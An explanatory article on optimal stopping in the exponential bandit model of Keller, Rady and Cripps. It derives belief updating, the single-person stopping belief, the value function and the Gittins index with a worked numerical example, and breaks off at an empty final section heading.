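# When to give up on an uncertain project: optimal stopping in the exponential bandit model of Keller, Rady and Cripps

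## The model: a known payoff, an uncertain project, and belief that falls without success

An exponential bandit is a decision problem in which a person can take a known payoff or work on a project that may be good or worthless. A good project produces successes at random times and a worthless one never produces any, so only a success can show which kind it is. A long run without success could be due to bad luck or a worthless project, and the person has to decide how long to continue before giving up. The standard treatment is *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005), which deals mainly with several people who work on the same kind of project and watch each other's results.

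In the working version of their paper, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004) start with drug trials. A health authority has an established drug with a known chance of curing a disease, and a new drug that is either much more effective or little better than a placebo. It must decide what fraction of patients gets each drug. As patients on the new drug fail to recover, the authority grows more pessimistic about it. Their model uses the limiting case in which a bad new drug does nothing at all, so the first cure shows that the drug is good, and everybody adopts it. Their other example is an unexplored oil site, which may hold more oil than the existing site or none.

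The model relies heavily on the limiting case in which a bad project never succeeds. In a real drug trial, some patients get better on a placebo, so one recovery would prove very little. The oil site is closer to the model, because a site without oil never produces any.

### Where the model comes from

"Bandit" is slang for a slot machine. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) describes the classic problem as a player facing several "one-armed bandits" whose average payouts may differ. With each pull, the player earns money and also learns something about that machine. *Bandit Problems* (Bergemann and Välimäki) calls the two motives exploitation (playing the arm, or machine, that currently looks best) and exploration (trying arms to find out which is best). The exponential bandit has two arms, and the player already knows the payoff of one.

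Economists came to such problems through Michael Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974). Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), a still earlier version of the exponential bandit paper, credits Rothschild with starting the economics literature on active Bayesian learning, in which people choose their actions partly to learn from the results. Each trial of an arm in Rothschild's model has two possible outcomes, and the exponential bandit is a simple continuous-time version of this. The mathematician E. L. Presman had already treated the one-person case in *Poisson version of the two-armed bandit problem with discounting* (1990), which the journal received in October 1987.

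Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris extended the problem to several players in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999). The players face copies of the same risky arm, which pays a continuous flow with Brownian noise (the continuous-time limit of many small independent shocks). Good and bad news arrives constantly, so belief keeps moving up and down. This is hard to handle mathematically, and Bolton and Harris considered only equilibria in which all players behave alike. Keller, Rady and Cripps replaced the noisy flow with rare lump sums. Murto's lecture outline in *Topics in Game Theory* (2022) shows how close the two models are by deriving both from a game played in short periods, as the length of the periods goes to zero. The limit is the Keller, Rady and Cripps model if the risky arm pays a fixed prize with a small probability each period, and the Bolton and Harris model if it pays a small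 amount with a normally distributed error.

The lump-sum version became the more common choice because its equations have explicit solutions. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, say that most of the literature uses it.

### The two arms

Time is continuous and has no end date. At each moment the decision-maker divides one unit of a resource, such as working time or a stream of patients, between the two arms, putting a fraction k on the risky arm and the rest on the safe arm.

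The safe arm pays s per unit of time. This can be the average of a steady random stream, so a drug with a known cure rate counts as safe. The safe arm also need not be a rival project. In the oil case, *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) treats it as the opportunity cost of the resources used for drilling.

The risky arm is the project. If it is good, it pays lump sums at random times. Over a short time dt, a good project at a fraction k of full use pays one with probability kλdt, where λ is the arrival rate at full use. The lump sums may differ in size, but their mean h is known and constant. A good project in full use therefore pays g = λh per unit of time on average. A bad project never pays anything. The first lump sum is called the breakthrough.

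Keller and colleagues assume 0 < s < g. If g were no larger than s, even a good project would be no better than the safe arm, so there would be no reason to find out whether the project was good. If s were zero, continuing a bad project would mean giving up nothing, so there would be no reason to stop. Under the assumption, the decision-maker wants the risky arm if it is good and the safe arm if it is bad, so information about the project is valuable.

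The decision-maker does not know whether the project is good or bad. The prior p₀ is the probability at the start that it is good, and p is that probability at any later moment. Everything else (s, h, λ and the rule that bad projects never pay) is known from the beginning. This is a strong assumption, because someone who gives up on a real project may also be unsure of λ, and so of whether even a good project would have succeeded soon enough for them to see it.

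Later payoffs count for less, at the discount rate r. The aim is to choose k at each moment so as to maximise the expected value of

∫ r e^(−rt) [(1 − k)s + kgp] dt,

where the integral runs over all future time. The bracket is the expected payoff at one moment: s on the share that stays safe, and gp on the share that goes to the project. The factor r in front only fixes the units. With it, taking the safe arm for ever is worth exactly s and a project known to be good is worth exactly g, so that the value of any plan can be compared directly with the two payoff rates.

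A set of numbers helps from here on, with payoffs in points and time in seconds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | payoff of the safe arm | 10 points per second |
| h | mean size of a lump sum | 2,500 points |
| λ | arrival rate on a good project in full use | 1/100 per second |
| g = λh | average payoff of a good project | 25 points per second |
| r | discount rate | 1/120 per second |
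| p₀ | prior | 0.5 |

So the project is equally likely to yield 25 points per second or nothing, while the alternative yields a certain 10. With r = 1/120, a payoff two minutes away counts for about 37% of its face value. The same calculation applies to a person who does not discount but faces a constant risk, 1/120 per second, that the whole opportunity will end. Experimenters generally use this second interpretation because a random end is easier to arrange in a laboratory than impatience.

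### The wait for a breakthrough

Suppose for a moment that the project is good and in full use. How long until the first lump sum? Cut a stretch of time t into n equal pieces. Each piece passes without a lump sum with probability of about 1 − λt/n, and the pieces are independent, so the chance that all of them pass without one is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter this tends to

P(no breakthrough by time t | good) = e^(−λt).

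This is the exponential distribution, which gives the model its name. Its mean is 1/λ, or 100 seconds in the example. The median wait for a good project is only 69 seconds, because a few very long waits pull the mean up. After 100 seconds, 37% of good projects have not yet produced a payoff, and after 300 seconds, 5% still have not. If the project receives a constant fraction k of the resource, the distribution keeps its shape and the mean wait becomes 1/(kλ), so using half the resource doubles the mean wait.

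The exponential wait is memoryless, which means that time already spent waiting does not change the distribution of the time still to go. For someone who has already waited t, the chance of waiting at least a further u is e^(−λ(t+u)) divided by e^(−λt), which equals e^(−λu) and does not depend on t. A person who knew that the project was good, and had worked for five minutes without a lump sum, would still wait another 100 seconds on average.

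The exponential wait fits projects in which earlier failures make the next attempt no easier and no harder. It doesn't fit the many projects in which work accumulates towards a finish, such as building a bridge, because the remaining wait shrinks with every day of work. It doesn't fit a search through a finite area either. If an oil company knows that a site contains oil and has drilled nine tenths of it without finding any, the oil must lie in the last tenth. The exponential wait probably fits research only in part, since some research is steady work towards a finish and some depends on having the right idea.

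Memorylessness holds only for someone who knows that the project is good. The decision-maker is uncertain, and so expects a breakthrough at the rate λp. In the example, that rate starts at one in 200 per second. It falls as failures accumulate, entirely because they lower p, the probability that the project is good.

### How belief changes without a breakthrough

Let the current belief be p, and put the whole resource on the project for a short time dt. If the project is good, nothing happens with probability 1 − λdt. If it is bad, nothing happens with certainty. Bayes' rule gives the new belief as the share of the "nothing happened" cases in which the project is good:

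p + dp = p(1 − λdt) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − λdt)].

The denominator equals 1 − pλdt. Subtracting p from both sides leaves −λp(1 − p)dt over that denominator, which is as good as 1 when dt is tiny. Hence

dp = −λp(1 − p)dt.

The belief p falls for as long as no success arrives. It falls slowly when p is close to 1, because a confident person puts the lack of success down to bad luck, and when p is close to 0, because there is little belief left to lose. It falls fastest at p = 1/2, where the person is most uncertain. In the example, it starts falling at a quarter of a percentage point per second.

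Renault and colleagues use separate trials instead of continuous time, so their formula is the same one before taking the limit. After one failed trial with success probability λ, belief p becomes p(1 − λ) / [p(1 − λ) + 1 − p]. If each second of the example is one trial, the first failure lowers belief from 0.5 to 0.49749. The continuous formula gives 0.49750, so for most purposes either formula will do.

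The equation becomes much simpler in terms of odds. The odds that the project is good are p/(1 − p), so a belief of 0.5 is odds of 1 and a belief of 0.8 is odds of 4. In Bayes' rule above, a silent moment multiplies the weight on "good" by 1 − λdt and leaves the weight on "bad" alone. The odds therefore shrink by the factor 1 − λdt, whatever they were before, and over a time t of full use

odds at t = odds at the start × e^(−λt).

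Take logarithms and the curve turns into a straight line:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] − λt.

The log-odds fall at the constant rate λ. Every second of failure carries the same weight of evidence, at the beginning and at the end, for an optimist and for a pessimist. Only the translation back into probabilities makes the path of belief look curved. In the example the odds halve every 69 seconds. (Keller and colleagues use the inverse ratio, Ω = (1 − p)/p, which is the odds that the project is bad; its logarithm rises at the rate λ.)

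| Seconds of failure | Odds | Belief | Chance of getting this far without a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 91% |
| 40.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 83% |
| 69 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 68% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 57% |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 52% |

In this model, the belief that the project is good never reaches zero. After five minutes without a success, there is still about one chance in twenty that the project is good, so anyone who stops does so without proof that it is bad.

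### Why silence is bad news and one success is enough

In the model of Keller, Rady and Cripps, belief falls without a success because only a good project can produce one. Hörner and Skrzypacz consider a version in which a good project produces breakthroughs at one rate and a bad project produces costly breakdowns at another. While nothing happens, belief falls at a speed proportional to the breakthrough rate minus the breakdown rate. If breakdowns are more frequent, belief rises instead, as it does for a machine that has not yet failed during a reliability test. If the two rates are equal, the absence of events is uninformative and belief stays constant.

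A breakthrough immediately raises the decision-maker's belief that the project is good to 1. In Bayes' rule after a lump sum, the numerator is pλdt, and the denominator is pλdt plus the probability of a lump sum from a bad project, which is zero. The ratio is therefore 1 for any p above zero, whether 0.01 or 0.9. Later lump sums arrive at random intervals and add no information. The size of a lump sum is also uninformative, since only a good project pays anything. The decision-maker stays with the project for ever and earns an average of 25 points per second.

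Belief therefore declines smoothly and predictably unless a success makes it jump up, which can happen only once. Hörner and Skrzypacz attribute the model's tractability to this, since the model is effectively deterministic until a success arrives. A person can work out at the start exactly what they will believe after 40 or 400 seconds of failure.

Belief falls as long as there is no breakthrough, but its expected change is zero. Over the first 40.5 seconds of the example, there is a 1/6 chance of a breakthrough, which raises belief from 0.5 to 1, and a 5/6 chance of no breakthrough, which lowers it to 0.4. The average is 1/6 + (5/6 × 0.4) = 0.5, because the unlikely but larger jump balances the likely, gradual decline. The same is true of any rational belief, since someone who expected their belief to fall on average should lower it now.

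### Why belief is all that matters about the past

A decision-maker whose belief p is 0.4 may have started at 0.5 and failed for 40.5 seconds, or may have just started at 0.4. The model's assumptions make the decision the same in both cases. The exponential wait is memoryless, so past work affects the chance of success only through what it implies about the kind of project. The payoffs, arrival rate and discount rate are constant and the horizon is infinite, so the future looks the same from every date. Only the evidence from the past still matters, and p summarizes all of it. Economists call such a quantity a state variable, because someone who knows it doesn't need to know the rest of the history.

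With a deadline, the decision to continue would depend on the time left as well as on belief. Hudja and Woods note in their survey that the incentive to experiment generally weakens as a fixed end date approaches, because there is less time to use what one learns.

The points a person has given up during a long spell without success are a sunk cost, so they have no bearing on whether to continue. But the spell itself is important evidence against the project. Someone who thinks "we have put too much into this to stop now" is therefore making two mistakes here, counting the sunk cost and overlooking the evidence.

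Belief also stays constant while the decision-maker uses the safe arm, because the safe arm gives no information about the project. If it was right to switch to the safe arm at some belief, it is therefore right to stay there. A single decision-maker only has to choose how long to persist without a breakthrough, which makes the bandit problem one of optimal stopping.

### How much work it takes to lower belief

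The straight line makes it easy to find the time between any two beliefs. To fall from p to a lower belief q, with the project in full use and no breakthrough, takes

t = (1/λ) × {ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[q/(1 − q)]}.

As belief falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the odds fall from 1 to 2/3, which takes 100 × ln 1.5, or about 40.5 seconds. The fall from 0.9 to 0.5 takes about 220 seconds, as does the fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The payoffs and the discount rate help determine the belief at which a person should stop, but they don't affect how fast belief falls.

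Now let the effort vary, or let several people work at once. Keller and colleagues assume that all the risky arms are of the same kind (all good or all bad), that the lump sums arrive independently on each, and that everyone sees everything, so that all players share one belief. Write K for the total resource on risky arms at a given moment, added up over players. They call this the intensity of experimentation. Summed over time it gives the amount of experimentation. The chance that nobody has a breakthrough in a short time dt, if the arms are good, is 1 − Kλdt, and the derivation goes through as before with Kλ in place of λ:

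dp = −Kλp(1 − p)dt.

The log-odds now fall at the rate Kλ. Each unit of work takes the same bite out of them whoever does it and whenever they do it. This gives a lemma that matters a good deal once there is more than one player: if nobody has a breakthrough and all experimentation ends when belief has fallen from p₀ to q, then the total amount of experimentation is

(1/λ) × {ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] − ln[q/(1 − q)]},

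however the players have spread it over time and among themselves. To prove it, divide the equation for dp by −λp(1 − p), so that K dt stands alone on one side, and integrate. K never has to be constant, or even known.

In the example, the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after a total of 40.5 seconds of full effort without a success, however that effort is divided between people or spread over time. One person at full effort takes 40.5 seconds, two people at full effort take 20.3 seconds, and one person at half effort takes 81 seconds. Someone who works in bursts, with rests in between, may take an hour.

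Cripps and colleagues picture a good risky arm as having a hidden threshold, drawn at random from an exponential distribution. The breakthrough comes when total use of the arm reaches that threshold. This makes the lemma almost obvious, because what anyone can learn about the arm depends only on its total use, not on calendar time.

The lemma depends on arrivals being strictly proportional to effort. If two teams together found things more than twice as fast as one, or got in each other's way, the schedule would matter. The lemma also covers only the runs in which nothing is found. On a good project a breakthrough may end the work early, so someone in the example who plans to continue until belief falls to 0.4 will experiment for 37 seconds on average, not 40.5. Schedules also differ in value, because faster work brings a breakthrough sooner and discounting makes an earlier breakthrough worth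 more. A group that works slowly may therefore be much worse off than one that does the same amount of experimentation quickly.

### The myopic belief

At the start of the example the project is attractive even to someone who cares nothing for information. Its expected payoff right now is gp = 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 points per second, against 10 on the safe arm. As belief falls, so does gp, and the two arms draw level when gp = s. Keller and colleagues call the belief at which this happens the myopic belief:

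p = s/g = 10/25 = 0.4.

The decision-maker reaches this point after those 40.5 seconds of failure. From then on, the project is expected to earn less per second than the known payoff. At a belief of 0.3, for instance, it earns an expected 7.5 points per second, which is 2.5 fewer than the known payoff.

A person who looked only at the current payoff would quit when their belief fell to 0.4. By then a third of good projects would have had their breakthrough, and this person would abandon the other two thirds. At 0.4, both arms yield 10 points per second on average, but the risky arm is better because it also has about a 0.4% chance per second of revealing that it will yield 25 points per second from then on. The safe arm gives no information. A forward-looking person therefore continues past the myopic belief, accepting a loss for a while, and stops at a lower belief.

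## The belief at which one decision-maker should stop

A forward-looking person stops at a belief below the myopic one, and a single comparison is enough to find it exactly. Suppose the person's belief has fallen to p and they are about to switch to the safe arm for good. They could instead work on the project for one more second, then switch if nothing happens. On average they would give up s − gp points in that second, the safe payoff minus the project's expected payoff. But with probability λp they would have a breakthrough, and after that they would earn g per second forever instead of s.

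In the example, a breakthrough raises the average payoff from 10 to 25 points per second. At a discount rate of 1/120, an extra 15 points per second for ever is worth 15 × 120 = 1,800 points today. One second of work brings a breakthrough with probability p/100, so that chance is worth 18p points, and the second costs 10 − 25p. The two are equal when 43p = 10, or p = 0.2326. At a belief of 0.3, the extra second costs 2.5 points and is worth 5.4, so the person should go on. At 0.2 it costs 5 points and is worth 3.6, so they should already have stopped. (The first lump sum, 2,500 points on average, is not part of the 1,800, because the expected payoff of 25p already includes it.)

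With letters in place of numbers, the lasting gain is worth (g − s)/r today. Setting the cost equal to the chance of that gain, and multiplying both sides by r, gives

r(s − gp) = λp(g − s).

Collecting the terms in p gives rs = p[rg + λ(g − s)]. Since rg is the same as r(g − s) + rs, the stopping belief for one person is

p∗₁ = rs / [(r + λ)(g − s) + rs].

### Why one more instant is enough to consider

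The comparison covers only one more second, although the person could also plan to work for another ten minutes. Longer plans change nothing, because each of them is a string of such seconds. Take the plan of working until time T and switching then if there has been no breakthrough. Its payoff exceeds that of the safe arm by

∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) S(t) [λp(t)(g − s) − r(s − gp(t))] dt,

where S(t) is the chance of no breakthrough by time t, and p(t) is the belief at that time. The bracket is the benefit of one instant of work minus its cost. As belief falls, a breakthrough becomes less likely and the project's expected payoff drops, so the bracket shrinks steadily and crosses zero once, at p∗₁. The best plan includes every instant before the crossing and none after it.

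This shortcut works because belief can only fall while no success arrives. In the noisy model of Bolton and Harris, a person about to give up may receive slightly good news and want to continue. The simple comparison then leaves out part of the value of an instant of work, the part that depends on what the person would do next.

### The Bellman equation

Dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a position from the values of the positions that can follow it, leads to the same stopping belief. It takes longer, but it also gives the opportunity's value at every belief. Keller and colleagues derive the result for any number of people who maximise their joint payoff. The steps below cover the case of one person.

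Let u(p) be the value function, meaning the highest expected payoff that a person with belief p can achieve. It is the payoff over the next instant plus the discounted value of the position after it, when the person chooses the best share k to put on the project:

u(p) = max over k of { r[(1 − k)s + kgp]dt + e^(−r dt) E[u(p + dp)] }.

Two things can happen in the instant. With probability kλp dt there is a breakthrough, and the value jumps to g. Otherwise belief slips by kλp(1 − p)dt, and the value becomes u(p) − kλp(1 − p)u′(p)dt, where u′ is the slope of the value function. Put both into the equation, replace e^(−r dt) by 1 − r dt, and drop the terms in dt², which are negligible. Then subtract u(p) from both sides, divide by r dt and rearrange. The result is the Bellman equation in its useful form:

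u(p) = s + max over k of k[b(p) − c(p)],

with c(p) = s − gp and b(p) = λp[g − u(p) − (1 − p)u′(p)]/r.

The term c is the opportunity cost of the project, the same quantity as in the one-second comparison. The term b is the value of the information the work produces. It has two parts, which Hörner and Skrzypacz label the jump in value if news arrives and the drift in value if none does. The jump is a gain of g − u(p) and arrives at rate λp. The drift is a small, steady loss, because the opportunity becomes slightly less valuable with each further instant of failure.

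### Why the rule is all-or-nothing and final

In the Bellman equation, k multiplies b − c. Putting half the resource on the project halves both the cost and the information, so if half is better than nothing, all of it is better still. The person should therefore use the project fully when b is greater than c and leave it entirely when b is smaller. When the two are equal, the split makes no difference. A compromise, such as keeping a tenth of the staff on a doubtful project, is never better than both extremes. This conclusion comes from the assumption that breakthroughs arrive in proportion to effort. If the first hours of work each day were more productive than the last, partial effort could be best.

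There is also only one belief at which the person switches. *Bandit Problems with Lévy Processes* (Cohen and Solan, 2014) derives this from the shape of the value function. The expected payoff of a plan fixed in advance is p times its payoff on a good project plus 1 − p times its payoff on a bad one, which is a straight line in p. The value function is the highest of these lines at each belief, so it is convex (it bends upwards). It equals s at p = 0 and never falls below s, because the safe arm is always available. It therefore stays flat at s up to some belief, where the person switches, and rises from there on.

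The switch is final as long as the payoffs stay the same, because belief stays constant on the safe arm. Suppose the person in the example has stopped at 0.2326 and the safe payoff then drops unexpectedly from 10 points to 5. The stopping belief drops to 0.102, which is below their current belief, so they should go back to the project.

### Solving for the value function

Above the stopping belief k = 1, and the Bellman equation becomes a differential equation:

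λp(1 − p)u′(p) + (r + λp)u(p) = (r + λ)gp.

Its general solution is

u(p) = gp + C(1 − p)[(1 − p)/p]^(r/λ),

where C is a constant still to be found. It is easy to check that gp satisfies the equation by itself, and that the second term satisfies it with zero on the right-hand side. The equation leaves C open because it describes only what happens while the person is working. It contains nothing about when they will stop, and each possible stopping belief has its own C.

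Two conditions settle the matter. The first, value matching, requires that the value at the stopping belief equal s. A person who is just about to take the safe arm for ever holds something worth exactly s, so the value cannot jump there. For a stopping belief q, this gives

C = (s − gq) / {(1 − q)[(1 − q)/q]^(r/λ)}.

Value matching holds for every q, good or bad, so it cannot tell the person which one to choose. The second condition, smooth pasting, does that. It requires the value function to meet the flat line at s without a kink, so that u′ = 0 at the stopping belief. The reason becomes clear when u(q) = s goes into the differential equation:

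λq(1 − q)u′(q) = λq(g − s) − r(s − gq).

The right-hand side is the net gain from one more instant of work, as in the elementary argument. A positive slope at q, such as the slope of 25 at the myopic belief of 0.4, therefore means the person stops too early. A negative slope means they stop too late, since just above q their plan is worth less than the safe arm. The slope is zero only at p∗₁, so smooth pasting is equivalent to the elementary argument's indifference condition.

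Smooth pasting holds in only some stopping problems. Cohen and Solan expect it here because belief moves gradually into the region where stopping is best. If bad news could make belief jump past the boundary, they would expect a kink in the value function there.

The argument so far gives a candidate strategy but does not prove that it is optimal. Cohen and Solan prove that the cut-off strategy is the only optimal one for a wide class of payoff processes, including rare lump sums and a steady flow with Brownian noise. When the payoffs are lump sums that only a good project produces, their cut-off is the formula above.

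### What the opportunity is worth

With C filled in, the value above the stopping belief is

u(p) = gp + (s − gp∗₁) × (1 − p)/(1 − p∗₁) × [odds at p∗₁ / odds at p]^(r/λ).

The first term, gp, is the payoff from committing to the project for ever. The rest is the value of being able to stop, which is the product of three factors. The factor s − gp∗₁ is the gain per second from stopping at p∗₁ instead of carrying on regardless. The factor (1 − p)/(1 − p∗₁) is the chance that belief falls to p∗₁ before a breakthrough comes. The last factor discounts the gain for the time this fall takes.

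At the prior of 0.5, never stopping is worth 12.5 points per second. Being able to stop adds about 1.01, which is the 4.19 points per second that stopping saves, times the 65% chance of needing to stop, times a discount factor of 0.37 for the wait of about two minutes. The opportunity is therefore worth about 13.5 points per second, against 10 for never trying the project. Someone who learned the truth about the project at the start would expect 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 10 = 17.5, which is 4 points more because they would not have to learn by trying it.

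| Belief | Never stopping, gp | Value of being able to stop | Value function, u(p) | Cost of working, s − gp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2326 | 5.81 | 4.19 | 10.00 | 4.19 |
| 0.30 | 7.50 | 2.86 | 10.36 | 2.50 |
| 0.40 | 10.00 | 1.70 | 11.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 12.50 | 1.01 | 13.51 | −2.50 |
| 0.70 | 17.50 | 0.30 | 17.80 | −7.50 |
| 0.90 | 22.50 | 0.03 | 22.53 | −12.50 |

The value of being able to stop equals the value of information, b. While the person is working, the Bellman equation is u = s + b − (s − gp), which simplifies to u = gp + b. The two values are equal because information is useful here only if it can change what the person does, and the only change someone working on the project can make is to stop. A confident person will probably never stop, so information is worth little to them. At a belief of 0.9, it is worth 0.03 points per second.

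In the table, the value of information exceeds the cost of working at every belief above 0.2326 and equals it at 0.2326. Between 0.4 and 0.2326 the cost is positive, so the person knowingly earns less on average than the safe arm pays. The shortfall grows from almost nothing to 4.19 points per second. This phase lasts a little over a minute in the example, and the optimal plan's entire advantage over quitting at the myopic belief of 0.4 comes from it. Someone who quits at 0.4 has the same expected payoff from the start as someone who never quits, 12.5, because the two arms pay the same on average at that belief. The option to stop raises the expected payoff only if the person uses it at a belief below 0.4, where the safe arm pays more on average.

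Small errors in the stopping belief reduce the expected payoff very little. From a prior of 0.5, the highest expected payoff is 13.51, compared with 13.48 for a person who stops at 0.2 and 13.38 for one who stops at 0.3. Stopping at 0.4 lowers the payoff by a full point from the maximum.

### How the stopping belief responds to payoffs, speed and patience

The formula for p∗₁ is easier to read in odds:

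p∗₁/(1 − p∗₁) = [s/(g − s)] × [r/(r + λ)].

The first factor is the odds at the myopic belief, which are 2/3 in the example. The second factor, r/(r + λ), is always below 1, so the stopping belief is always below s/g. If r is the risk per second that the whole opportunity ends, this factor is the chance that it ends before a good project in full use has its first success. In the example, that chance is 5/11. Multiplying the two factors gives odds of 10/33, or a belief of 0.2326.

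Payoffs enter only through the first factor, while the speed of learning and patience enter only through the second. Cohen and Solan find the same separation in their wider class of problems, where a single number captures the effects of information and discounting. For the exponential bandit that number is r/λ, the mean wait for a breakthrough on a good project (1/λ) divided by the time scale on which the person discounts (1/r).

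| Change from the example | Myopic belief | Stopping belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.233 |
| Safe payoff s falls to 5 | 0.20 | 0.102 |
| Safe payoff s rises to 15 | 0.60 | 0.405 |
| Lump sums twice as large (g = 50) | 0.20 | 0.102 |
| Lump sums twice as frequent but half as large (g = 25) | 0.40 | 0.164 |
| Lump sums twice as frequent, same size (g = 50) | 0.20 | 0.068 |
| Discount rate r halved | 0.40 | 0.164 |
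| Discount rate r doubled | 0.40 | 0.294 |

A higher safe payoff s raises the stopping belief, because the person forgoes more with each second on the project and gains less from a breakthrough. The stopping belief approaches 1 as s approaches g, and 0 as s approaches 0. In the row with s = 15, a project with a prior of 0.5 has an initial expected payoff of 12.5 points per second, 2.5 less than the safe arm. The person should still start it, because 0.5 is above the stopping belief of 0.405.

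A larger g lowers the stopping belief, because the prize is bigger and the project also pays more while the person is waiting to find out. The effect of λ depends on whether the size of the lump sums changes too. If lump sums come twice as often but are half as large, g stays at 25 and only learning speeds up, so the stopping belief falls to 0.164, as it does when r is halved. If they come twice as often and keep their size, g also doubles, and the stopping belief falls to 0.068.

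Patience matters because experimenting gives up income now for a possible gain later. As the discount rate r grows without limit, r/(r + λ) tends to 1 and the stopping belief rises to s/g, the belief at which a myopic person stops. As r tends to zero, so does the stopping belief. At any belief above zero, a sufficiently patient person would carry on, since a permanent gain outweighs any finite period of losses. At a prior of 0.5, the value of the opportunity then approaches 17.5, the same as if the person could learn immediately whether the project was good. A very low λ with g held at 25 has the same effect on the stopping belief as extreme impatience, because such a project pays enormous sums so rarely that working on it reveals almost nothing in any period the person cares about.

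### The prior does not matter

The formula does not include the prior p₀, so two people who start at 0.9 and 0.5 should both stop at 0.2326 if they face the same payoffs, arrival rate and discount rate. The prior affects only whether to start at all (someone at 0.2 should not) and how long to continue without a success, which is longer for the person who starts at 0.9.

If priors are accurate, the stopping belief is therefore also the share of abandoned projects that are good. In the example this is about 23%, whether people began as optimists or as doubters. Keller and colleagues count these cases as mistakes, though the person who stops has done nothing wrong, because avoiding more of them would mean giving up more in safe payoffs than the rescued projects would bring in. A lower safe payoff or more patience makes these mistakes rarer.

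### The link to the Gittins index

The same indifference condition can be turned round to put a price on a project. The Gittins index of a project is the certain payoff at which a person would be equally willing to continue with the project and to stop. Solving the condition for s instead of p gives, for an exponential bandit,

index = (r + λ)gp / (r + λp).

At a belief of 0.5, the project in the example has an index of about 17.2 points per second, although its current expected payoff is only 12.5. The index falls as failures accumulate, and reaches 10 when belief falls to 0.2326. Stopping at p∗₁ is therefore the same as leaving the project when its index drops to the payoff of the safe arm.

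The index is most useful to someone with several uncertain projects. Scully and Terenin (2025) set out the general result in *The Gittins Index*. If the projects are independent and each changes only while the person works on it, always working on the project with the highest index is optimal. The person can therefore assess each project separately, by comparing it with an imaginary safe arm. *Schedules and Prioritization* (Chen and Urgun, 2026) describes the index as a price of time, the price at which a project is just worth putting on hold.

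Suppose the person in the example has a second project, also at a belief of 0.5, which would pay 30 points per second on average if good but has a mean wait of 1,000 seconds. Its expected payoff is 15 points per second, compared with 12.5 for the first project. But its index is only about 15.8, lower than the first project's, because the person would take a long time to learn whether it is good. The person should begin with the first project and switch to the second if enough failures bring the first one's index down to 15.8.

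## How the prior sets the stopping time

A confident person takes longer than a doubtful one to reach the stopping belief, and we can calculate how much longer without tracking beliefs. A plan is a single number, the time T at which to switch if the project has not yet succeeded. In *Bandit Problems with Lévy Payoff Processes*, an earlier version of their paper, Cohen and Solan (2009) describe the optimal strategy both with and without beliefs, and think the version without them is arguably closer to how people see the problem. It is also easier to use, because a manager can tell a team to give up after two minutes without a success, and nobody on the team has to know Bayes' rule.

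### What a plan to stop at time T is worth

Suppose a person plans to work on the project until time T and then switch permanently to the safe arm. If a breakthrough comes before T, they stay with the project forever instead.

If the project is good, it pays an average of g per unit of time while the person uses it. They lose out only if no breakthrough has occurred by T, which has probability e^(−λT), because they then earn s instead of g from T onward. The period after T has a present-value weight of e^(−rT), so the plan is worth g − (g − s)e^(−(r+λ)T), which exceeds the safe payoff by (g − s)(1 − e^(−(r+λ)T)).

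If the project is bad, the person earns nothing until T and s afterwards. This is worth s × e^(−rT), which is s(1 − e^(−rT)) less than the safe payoff.

Weighting the two cases by the prior gives the value of the plan:

U(T) = s + p₀(g − s)(1 − e^(−(r+λ)T)) − (1 − p₀)s(1 − e^(−rT)).

The second term is the expected gain from the chance that the project is good, and the third is the expected loss from the chance that it is bad. A longer plan increases both. In the example, with a prior of 0.5, they change as follows (in points per second):

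| Stop after | Expected gain | Expected loss | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 30 seconds | 3.17 | 1.11 | 12.07 |
| 60 seconds | 5.00 | 1.97 | 13.04 |
| 119 seconds | 6.66 | 3.15 | 13.51 |
| 240 seconds | 7.41 | 4.32 | 13.08 |
| Never | 7.50 | 5.00 | 12.50 |

The gain approaches its limit sooner than the loss does. After a minute, the person has two thirds of the possible gain but only 39% of the possible loss. The gain levels off quickly because most good projects have their breakthrough early, after which a later deadline makes no difference. On a bad project, the person loses another 10 points every second, and later losses matter less only because of discounting.

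### The best time to stop

Extending the plan by a short time dt adds p₀(g − s)(r + λ)e^(−(r+λ)T)dt to the gain and (1 − p₀)rs e^(−rT)dt to the loss. The ratio of the extra gain to the extra loss is

[p₀/(1 − p₀)] × [(r + λ)(g − s)/(rs)] × e^(−λT).

As T grows, this ratio falls steadily towards zero, so it passes 1 at most once. Before that point a longer plan is better, and after it a shorter one is. Setting the ratio equal to 1 and solving for T gives the stopping time:

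T* = (1/λ) × ln{[p₀/(1 − p₀)] × (r + λ)(g − s)/(rs)}.

In the example, (r + λ)(g − s)/(rs) is 3.3. At a prior of 0.5 the odds are 1, so the first instant of work adds 3.3 times as much to the gain as to the loss. This ratio of gain to loss then shrinks by about 1% per second and reaches 1 after 100 × ln 3.3 ≈ 119 seconds.

If the ratio is already below 1 at the start, the logarithm is negative and the best plan is T* = 0. That happens when the prior is below 10/43, or 0.2326, which is the stopping belief p∗₁ from the earlier argument. The two approaches also agree for every higher prior. T* seconds of failure multiply the odds by e^(−λT*), which leaves them at rs/[(r + λ)(g − s)], exactly the odds at p∗₁. Another way to write the stopping time is therefore

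T* = (1/λ) × {ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] − ln[p∗₁/(1 − p∗₁)]},

which is the lemma of Keller and colleagues about the amount of experimentation, for one person at full effort. Hudja and Woods interpret a person's willingness to explore in the same way, as the time they will stay with the risky arm without any reward.

When the payoff is a noisy flow, as in the model of Bolton and Harris, the decision to stop has to depend on the results as well as the time elapsed. Cohen and Solan show that the rule is then to continue as long as the total payoff so far stays above a line that changes at a constant rate over time. The prior affects the height of this line, again through its log-odds, but not the slope.

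### How the stopping time responds to the prior

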